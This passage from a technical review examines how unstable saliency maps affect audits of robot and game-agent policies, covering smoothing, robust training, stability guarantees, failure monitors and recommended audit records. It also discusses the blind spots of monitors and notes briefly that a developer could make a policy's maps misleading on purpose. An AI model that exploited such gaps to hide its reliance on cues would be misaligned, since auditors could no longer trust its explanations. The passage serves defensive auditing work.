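The two-pixel network shows how smoothing can help. At the image (0.501, 0.499), blackening the first pixel lowers the output by 0.02, blackening the second lowers it by 0, and blackening both lowers it by 5.01. The raw map (10, 0) predicts drops of 5.01, 0 and 5.01, which gives an infidelity of 8.3. The smoothed map (5.06, 4.94) predicts drops of about 2.5, 2.5 and 5.0, which gives an infidelity of 4.1.

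For tiny changes, the raw map is more accurate than the smoothed one. Lowering the first pixel by 0.001 lowers the output by 0.01, exactly as the raw map predicts, while the smoothed map predicts half that drop. Smoothing therefore improved the map's predictions for large changes but worsened them for small ones, so part of the dispute is about which size of change a map should be accurate for.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that the infidelity of a smoothed map is at most

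C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original maps nearby. C₁ is small if the map varies much more than the function does, and C₂ is small if the map's errors at neighbouring images cancel. Smoothing is certain to help only if this factor is below 1, apart from small differences between the image and its neighbours. The theorem allows C₁ to be as high as 0.71, but the factor is negative once C₁ exceeds 0.25, so the bound is meaningful only below that.

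Their measurements on image classifiers mostly agree with the claim. Lower is better in every column:

| Map | CIFAR-10, instability | CIFAR-10, infidelity | ImageNet, instability | ImageNet, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
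| Guided backpropagation | 1.18 | 15.99 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.15 | 13.93 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Square | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing never made infidelity worse. On ImageNet, it roughly halved instability but left infidelity almost unchanged.

The last row suggests a trade-off between faithfulness and stability on ImageNet, but not a general one. Yeh and colleagues designed the Square map to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed, so its low infidelity is expected. On ImageNet it was also the least stable map in the table, but on MNIST it was both the most faithful and the most stable. Infidelity is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation scores better on it than the plain gradient, although guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when the upper layers of a network are randomised.

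The evidence for smoothing is weaker in a small user study by Yeh and colleagues. They trained two networks on pictures of birds and frogs with captions. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people had to tell from the maps which was which. They were right 47% of the time with gradient maps and 50% with SmoothGrad. Both results are about chance level, and with 32 answers per method, they differ by one answer. With a map designed to minimise infidelity for this task, people were right 88% of the time.

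The evidence suggests that a little smoothing can remove instability without making maps much less faithful to large changes, but it does not make an uninformative map informative.

### Retraining the policy

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain part of the link between adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, and clearer gradient maps. They define a network's robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest image that it classifies differently, and compare it with the alignment between the image x and its gradient map g:

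alignment = |x·g| / ‖g‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias term, robustness and alignment are equal. If the image is (3, 4), both are 3 for a classifier with weights (1, 0) and 5 for one with weights (3, 4). The more robust classifier's map looks more like the image.

For deep networks, the link between robustness and alignment holds only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with penalties of varying strength on the size of the loss gradient. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

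A map's alignment with the image is, however, a different property from its stability. A linear classifier has the same gradient map for every image, so its map is perfectly stable whether or not it resembles the image. Yeh and colleagues provide more direct evidence, reporting that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable and more faithful.

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared five ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained versions. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.15% to 56.25%, and DenseNet-161's from 77.14% to 66.12%. Gradient-based maps of the robust networks located the main object significantly better, but maps from masking methods did not, so an engineer who uses RISE, a masking method, would gain little. Training on a mixture of ordinary and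 altered images kept ResNet-50's accuracy at about 77%, but Nourelahi and colleagues did not find its maps better than those of the robust networks.

In the same study, ordinary networks always scored better on insertion tests and robust networks always scored better on deletion tests. The robust networks are less confident in general, which lowers both curves. These tests are therefore a poor way to compare how faithful two policies' maps are.

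Other training methods act on the gradients more directly. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made the maps less noisy, and that combining this with SmoothGrad reduced the noise most. Noack and colleagues penalise a network when its gradients are large or point away from a target map. Their method needs an already robust network to supply the target maps, and a robust network may be what the engineer is trying to build.

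Training could also penalize changes in the map itself, for example by adding ‖S(I) − S(I′)‖² for pairs of similar images. This is awkward with ReLU networks because the second derivatives it needs are zero almost everywhere. Dombrowski and colleagues had the same problem when searching for images with manipulated maps, so they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search.

Retraining does not help to audit an existing policy, because it produces a different policy that may rely on different objects. Clear maps from the new policy are therefore not evidence about the original.

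### What the guarantees cover

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses "stability" in a different sense. In that paper, an explanation is a set of image patches, such as the highest-scoring quarter in a saliency map, with the rest of the image blacked out. The explanation is stable if revealing more patches does not change the predicted class. In one unstable example, a classifier recognised a goldfish from the selected patches but switched to "axolotl" when one more patch was revealed.

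To obtain a guarantee, Xue and colleagues replace the classifier with an average over randomly masked images, in which each patch stays visible with probability λ. Revealing one more patch affects only the share λ of those images, so no class probability can change by more than λ. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, the class is safe for up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

additional patches. With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, r is 2. Even a completely certain classifier gets only 4 of the 64 patches. For a game character that is 51% for jumping and 49% for shooting, r is 0.08, which guarantees nothing.

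The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. Each prediction takes 64 runs of a network that was first fine-tuned on masked images. Accuracy still fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. The guarantee is also conservative, since a search for harmful additions often found none until they covered up to half of the image.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the averaged classifier. They reveal up to r further patches at random, run the unmodified model and count how often the class stays the same. To estimate this rate within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

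N ≥ log(2/δ) / 2ε²

random selections. An error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, or about a minute for π0.5. A weaker statement is cheaper. If the class survives in all of 59 runs, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the possible selections change it.

The stability rate can be high even if adding one particular patch always changes the class. Jin and colleagues cut images into 196 patches and selected 49, leaving 147. If one of those 147 contains a sticker that always changes the class, a random addition of up to ten patches includes it only about 7% of the time, so the rate is still about 93%.

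Mild averaging can raise the rate further. Jin and colleagues found that averaging with λ at 0.5 or above often improved stability with little loss of accuracy, particularly for transformers. At those settings, the older method could guarantee stability for at most one additional patch.

Both guarantees apply only to patches of a single fixed image. They don't cover noise or changes in light, and they don't limit which patches the map selects in the next frame. For example, if a car steers by the stronger of two equally clear lane markings, either marking alone is a stable explanation, so a map could flicker between them on every frame and still satisfy both guarantees.

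### From classifiers to agents

The experiments described here with SmoothGrad, softplus smoothing, robust training and guarantees all used classifiers, mostly of images. Random-mask methods have a longer record on agents, including Huber and colleagues' Atari agents and Zhang and colleagues' π0.5 tests. Applying the other methods to a policy requires care with several details.

Noise of 10% to 20% may change what a robot does, so the engineer should record the predicted movement for every noisy copy. If many copies lead to a clearly different movement, the average map describes the policy in situations other than the recorded one, and the noise should be weaker. A guarantee like the one Jin and colleagues offer could use a movement tolerance, such as 0.5 mm, instead of an unchanged class.

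When a policy receives several frames, independent noise in each one can look like motion. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two frames at a motionless pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and a policy that detects motion may react to it. Adding the same noise pattern to both frames avoids this because their difference stays the same. Softplus smoothing replaces ReLUs, so it has no effect on a network that has none. Many transformers already use smooth activations, so their unstable maps need another remedy.

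## What unstable maps can and cannot support in an audit

An auditor can use a saliency map to find suspicious cues, confirm that a policy relies on one of them, show that the policy does not rely on anything it shouldn't, or monitor it after deployment. Instability matters much more for some of these tasks than for others, because a wrongly highlighted region leads to an unnecessary check, while a region wrongly left dark may allow a faulty robot to pass the audit.

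### Finding suspicious cues

If a map highlights a bottle at the edge of the table in one frame out of twenty, the auditor can mask or move the bottle and see whether the robot's movement changes. If it doesn't, the map's lead was false and the check took a few minutes. The main drawback of instability here is the extra time, because a map that flickers over many objects gives the auditor many leads to check.

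An auditor can cut the number of leads by making ten slightly altered copies of each frame and following up only regions that the map highlights in at least five of them. If the map highlights a real cue in 60% of copies and an artefact in 5%, this rule keeps the real cue 83% of the time and the artefact about once in 16,000 cases. These figures assume that the copies are independent, which is optimistic. An artefact caused by the fill colour may appear in all ten, and a cue that the policy uses only at one brightness may appear in only one.

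It is also unclear which regions should count as suspicious. *TransMASK* (2026), a method for training robots from demonstrations, starts from the idea that a robust policy attends to the same features as a human expert. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, found cases where this does not hold. They trained three kinds of policy on a simulated task in which two robot arms open a box and hand over a hammer. The policy without memory had the maps that made most sense to people, but it coped worst with new backgrounds:

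| Policy | Success, original scene | Success, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No memory (BC-MLP) | 46% | 5% |
| Recurrent memory (BC-RNN) | 57% | 20% |
| Diffusion policy with recent frames | 89% | 58% |

The comparison of maps rests on a few examples from one task, and the policies differ in much more than their maps. The maps also explain the output of the image encoder, not the action. Still, the examples show why a strange map is not in itself a fault. In one, the map for the camera facing the robot did not highlight the handle of the box, apparently because the camera on the robot's wrist already showed it. An auditor who looked at only that camera's map would have mistaken this for a fault.

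Zhuang and colleagues also found that imperfect maps can be useful. During training they overlaid unrelated pictures on the camera images, faintly where the map was bright and strongly elsewhere. In simulation, the resulting policy's success rate with new backgrounds and added objects was 14 percentage points below the ordinary policy's rate in the original scene. For a policy trained with a uniform overlay, the gap was 24 points. To save time, they mostly reused maps stored earlier in training, and on three tasks this worked as well as computing new ones. The training evidently tolerates some error in each map, because it uses thousands of them and no conclusion rests on any single one.

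Comparing saliency maps with human judgment produces many leads for an auditor to investigate. In the navigation study by Makowski and colleagues, 34% to 58% of the brightest 1% of pixels lay outside the regions that people had marked as important, depending on the model and the explanation method. For one model, DualVLN, the marked regions contained 42% of the brightest 1% of pixels in the integrated-gradients maps and 40% of the brightest half. A map unrelated to the marks would also give two nearly equal percentages, so in that case a bright spot outside the marked regions gives an auditor little reason to investigate.

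Which frames an auditor looks at may matter more than the maps. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed people video summaries of agents playing Pac-Man, with or without saliency maps. People understood the agents better when the summaries showed important moments instead of random ones. Adding maps did not significantly improve people's performance in most cases, though there was some evidence that maps helped them see what information an agent used. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at moments when the choice of action has large consequences, such as just before a gripper closes.

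### Confirming reliance on a suspected cue

Once an auditor suspects a particular cue, the stability of the map matters much less, because the evidence then comes from changing the cue. Beylier and colleagues measured how much of the saliency fell on the bricks in Breakout. The share was about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, although the PPO, A2C and QR-DQN agents reached similar scores. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the other agents played about as well as before.

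As a control, they recoloured the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so an unfamiliar colour alone was not enough to cause the failure. The test does not show what the agents used the bricks for. The agents may have aimed at particular bricks, or the new colour may have interfered with how they recognised the ball in front of the bricks.

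For a robot, the equivalent test is to mask or move the suspected object and a control object in many frames. A count such as "the bottle changed the movement in 12 of 50 frames" is more useful than a yes or no, since a policy may use a cue only in some phases of a task. If the map also highlighted the bottle in those 12 frames and in no others, the auditor learns that the map works for this cue.

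A high score cannot take the place of such a test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a large family of explanation methods. Their theorem assumes that

- the method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a baseline;
- the method is linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores;
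- the possible models are varied enough to behave differently near the input while still getting the same scores, which is easily true of neural networks.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Using scores from such methods to infer how the output responds to small changes to the input may be no better than random guessing.

An example with a single input x shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1, and consider three functions that all go from an output of 0 at the baseline to an output of 1 at the real input. Completeness forces the score of x to be 1 in each case:

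| Function | Score of x | Output if x falls to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Reaches 1 at x = 0.9, then stays flat | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 | 1 | 1.10 |

A slight drop in x lowers the first output, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third. No one could use the scores to tell the functions apart, even if the scores were stable. Running each function once at x = 0.95 does distinguish them, and Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend answering a specific question about a model by querying it repeatedly.

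The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in trained policies. An auditor who knows more about the policy, for instance that its output is nearly linear between the baseline and the image, can infer more from the scores. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, attention weights or the Interventional Significance Score of Zhang and colleagues, because they are not complete, but they have the other weaknesses described in earlier sections.

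### Showing that no unwanted reliance exists

A map that doesn't highlight the wallpaper is weak evidence that the policy ignores it. If a function of one input x rises from its baseline value and returns to it at the real input, integrated gradients gives x a score of zero, even if the output changes steeply there. An occlusion map can also be blank when two cues are redundant, because covering one leaves the other visible. And if an unstable map highlights the wallpaper only occasionally, it will miss the wallpaper in most of the frames an auditor inspects.

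Suppose that the policy relies on an unwanted cue in a share p of frames, and that the map shows this reliance with probability s when it occurs. The chance that n independent frames all look clean is

(1 − ps)ⁿ

If all n maps are clean, then with 95% confidence p is at most about

3 / (ns)

With 300 clean maps and a method that never misses, p is at most 1%. If the method detects the reliance only one time in five, p could be as high as 5% with the same 300 maps, and the auditor would need 1,500 clean maps to bring the limit back to 1%. The frames also have to be independent and typical of the robot's work. Three hundred successive frames from one run provide little more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

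The quantity s is hard to estimate. Planted cues give an estimate only for similar cues. Auditors worry most about unsuspected cues, such as a faint blur or a tint of the light, and nobody knows how often the map would reveal them. Even a perfect map will not show a cue that is absent from all the test images.

A behavioural test has the same limits, but it supports a narrower claim that is easier to defend. If an auditor changes the wallpaper in 300 independent scenes and the agent's movement never changes by more than 0.5 mm, then with 95% confidence such changes shift it by more than 0.5 mm in at most 1% of scenes like these. The result doesn't cover other cues, such as stickers. No finite set of maps or tests can establish that a policy relies on no unwanted cues, so the audit has to name the cues it rules out and the conditions in which it rules them out.

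### Monitoring a deployed policy

A monitor, by contrast, is meant to warn that the policy is about to fail. It can do this with unfaithful maps, as long as they look different before a failure.

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built such a monitor for a simulated self-driving car. It gives each saliency map, which they call an attention map, a single score for how unusual it is. One version of the score measures how much the map has changed since the previous frame, so it uses instability itself as the warning sign. The researchers caused failures with bad weather, poor light and deliberately damaged driving networks. The monitor predicted 98% of the failures, up to three seconds in advance, and did better than an existing failure predictor. The failures were injected in a simulator, so the figure may be lower on a real road.

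Flicker unrelated to failure makes a monitor less sensitive. Suppose the score in normal driving is normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 1.31 then gives a false alarm in one frame out of a thousand, and an approaching failure that raises the score to 1.5 triggers the alarm. If an unstable explanation method increases the standard deviation to 0.3, keeping the same false alarm rate requires a threshold of 1.93, and the monitor misses the failure.

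At 20 frames per second, even one false alarm per thousand frames means 72 an hour. Requiring the alarm to last for several frames reduces the number but shortens the warning time.

Some methods are also too slow to use while the agent is running. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the π0.5 policy computes new actions every 0.4 seconds, but one map takes about five seconds. They describe their score as a tool for offline analysis. A gradient map is much faster and more practical for live use.

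Before relying on a monitor, an auditor needs its rates of false alarms and missed failures on runs that were not used to choose the threshold. It is just as important to compare the monitor with one that uses only the camera image, because if fog makes both the image and the map unusual, the map may add nothing.

### Whether averaged maps are evidence

Some researchers would use saliency maps only to suggest hypotheses. They can cite the claims about Atari agents that Atrey and colleagues collected, hardly any of which were accompanied by an experiment, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. For these researchers, instability is a secondary problem, because even a perfectly stable map does not show what the policy would do if the scene changed. Beylier and colleagues, who use maps more than most, accept part of this view, stating that a saliency profile cannot by itself establish that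 a policy uses the highlighted features.

Others argue that this is too strict because it is based on single frames. If the scores come from altering the image and an auditor averages them over many episodes, random flicker largely cancels out and a measurable tendency remains.

The best example is the Nuisance Mass Ratio, which Zhang and colleagues compute from their interventional maps. Let H be the set of pixels with the highest scores, for instance the top 10%, and let N be the nuisance regions. The ratio for one frame is

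|H ∩ N| / |H|

where the bars count pixels. If 30 of the 100 brightest pixels lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. The researchers calculated the average ratio and the success rate for 41 simulated tasks, with five random seeds and 25 trials per seed. The correlation between the two was −0.77, so the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where more of the map fell on nuisance regions.

That was the best result from five cut-offs between 1% and 20%, but the others were only slightly weaker, so picking the best one exaggerates the link very little. The number of data points is a bigger concern, because all 205 come from one policy on 41 tasks, and repeating a task with a new seed adds little new information. Counting only the 41 tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.61 to −0.87. The link is therefore real in this set of tasks, and the ratio accounts for about 59% of the variation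 in success.

The cause of the link is less clear. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the 18 tasks it had seen in training and 24% of trials on the 23 new tasks. Unfamiliar tasks may both lower the success rate and spread the map over the background. If so, the ratio could separate familiar from unfamiliar tasks without predicting which of two familiar tasks will fail. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would help to test this explanation.

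The size of the nuisance regions may also contribute to the correlation between ratio and success. A random map's ratio equals the share of the frame that these regions cover, which might be 0.7 for a task with small objects and 0.4 for one with large objects. If small objects are also harder to grasp, ratio and success will be correlated even for random maps. An auditor should therefore report a random map's ratio next to that of the real map.

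A policy that ignores the wall can still have a high ratio. Suppose the masks divide the image into 49 cells, so the top 10% is about five cells, and the policy relies on only two cells. The other three in the top five are then there by chance or because of artefacts. If nuisance regions cover 60% of the remaining image, the expected ratio is roughly 0.6 × 3/5, or 0.36. A low ratio can also mislead. The definition counts the surface of the table as relevant to the task, so a policy that steers by a stain on the table would get a perfect score.

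Single frames show why averaging is necessary. In a task of closing a jar, Zhang and colleagues applied four kinds of input change at one fixed moment and calculated the ratio for each camera:

| Camera | Noise | Texture | Shape | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Overhead | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wrist | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

An auditor who had only the front camera's map could report that a quarter of the bright pixels were on nuisance regions, or more than half, depending on the input change. The table cannot show whether the policy really relied more on the background when the shapes were warped. The order of the cameras varies less, with the wrist camera lowest under every change, so a comparison between cameras may be reliable even where the exact ratios are not.

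The four front-camera values have a standard deviation of 0.14. If ratios in different episodes vary as much, the average over 25 independent episodes has a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish 0.25 from 0.50. Averaging does not remove an error that is the same in every frame, such as one caused by the fill. It also hides a policy's reliance on the wall when that reliance occurs only during the grasp, so the auditor should report the ratio for each phase.

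Beylier and colleagues give a second argument for averaged maps. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to compute each object's total score, then average it over about 50 fixed images to get a profile of the agent. Because the images stay the same throughout training, a change in the profile must come from the network's weights. Comparing two agents on the same images also cancels much of the effect of the images themselves, such as an object's size or the sharpness of its edges.

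The profiles also matched behaviour in a test where the researchers controlled the reward. They gave Pong a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' profiles still gave this ball some weight, and when an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it sometimes chose the worthless one. When the second ball did earn rewards, both the profiles and the choices shifted towards it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the preferences. The main patterns also appeared with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a masking method, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

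These profiles are good evidence of differences between groups of agents but much weaker evidence about any one decision, because an average over 50 images can be stable even when every individual map is unstable.

### The case for skipping maps

A more radical proposal is to leave out the map and measure behaviour directly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for agents in small grid worlds, where a few variables describe each state, such as the positions of a taxi, its passenger and the destination. Starting from one state, a program repeatedly changes one variable by one step and records the policy's action. It finds the robustness region, which is the set of all states it can reach without the action changing, and the smallest changes that do alter the action.

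In one state, a trained taxi agent picked up its passenger, and the robustness region contained just three states, which differed only in the destination. That is correct, because a pick-up should depend on where the taxi and the passenger are but not on where they are going next. In another state the agent drove south, and the region contained 125 states. In a different grid world, an agent moved forward in a state whose region had only two members, and shifting the agent by one cell made it turn instead. These results are exact and repeatable, and they don't rely on an explanation method whose instability could confuse the auditor.

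The method works because the worlds are small and the variables have clear meanings. Elashkin and Grumberg warn that raw pixels would make the results harder to interpret. For a robot, an engineer could vary the scene in a simulator, for example the positions of the cup and the bottle, the brightness and the texture of the table. Six such variables with ten settings each give a million scenes. At 0.079 seconds per run of π0.5, testing them all would take about 22 hours for a single decision, not counting rendering. Changing one variable at a time takes 54 extra runs, or about four seconds. This is slightly less time than one interventional map takes, and the results show directly which changes matter.

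Direct tests also show what happens after the first action. Makowski and colleagues blurred part of the stored images that navigation models use as memory. At fixed points along a recorded route, this changed AwareVLN's actions less than NaVILA's. Yet when the models had to complete the route themselves with 90% of the stored images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell more, from 58% to 16%, compared with 50% to 14% for NaVILA. The researchers found no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success, and they attribute robustness mainly to a model's ability to recover using its other inputs.

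This result does not contradict the Nuisance Mass Ratio. Makowski and colleagues compared four policies by how strongly they reacted, while the ratio compares tasks for one policy by where in the image it reacts. With only four models, they could also have missed a moderate correlation. But given this result, an auditor shouldn't assume the −0.77 figure holds for another kind of policy without checking.

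Without maps, someone has to decide which scene changes to test, and an engineer who never thinks of varying the sticker on the wall will not discover that the robot depends on it. A grid of masks covers the sticker along with everything else, but it produces unnatural images. The two approaches overlap, since an interventional map also records how behaviour responds to many small changes. It seems sensible to use maps to find possible dependencies and to base claims about them on scene changes. Averaged scores seem acceptable when they compare policies on the same images and a behavioural test has confirmed them. A developer could also make a policy's maps misleading on purpose, which is another reason to base claims on behaviour.

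### What to record about a map

A heatmap printed in an audit report without further details is almost impossible to check. The report should contain enough information for another engineer to compute the map again and to see what the auditor did about it. The entries below describe an invented audit of the robot with the cup and the bottle:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and frames | Version 14; 400 frames, ten chosen at random from each of 40 runs |
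| Explained output | Movement along the direction chosen on the original frame, with the same starting noise |
| Explanation method | 400 random masks on a 7 × 7 grid, 30% of cells visible, blurred fill |
| Repeat-run variation | Standard deviation of 3 percentage points in the cup's share of the map |
| Input change | Ten copies of each frame, dimmed by 1% to 5% |
| Stability of the map | Same brightest object in 71% of copies, against 24% for maps of unrelated frames |
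| Stability of the action | Movement within 0.5 mm of the original in 96% of copies |
| Leads | Eleven highlighted objects outside the task; seven tested, four not tested |
| Behavioural test | Moving the bottle changed the reach in 22 of 60 trials; moving a control box did so in 3 of 60 |
| Claim | The policy sometimes relies on the bottle; no claim about the four untested objects |

The auditor should choose frames as carefully as the method's settings, because anyone with 400 unstable maps can pick five that highlight only the cup or five that highlight only the bottle. The audit report should therefore state how many maps the auditor inspected and show each printed map alongside the maps for altered copies of the same frame.

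Listing the untested leads matters for a similar reason. If the robot later knocks over a glass because of a sticker on the wall, investigators can check whether the sticker was one of the four objects that a map highlighted but the auditor did not test.
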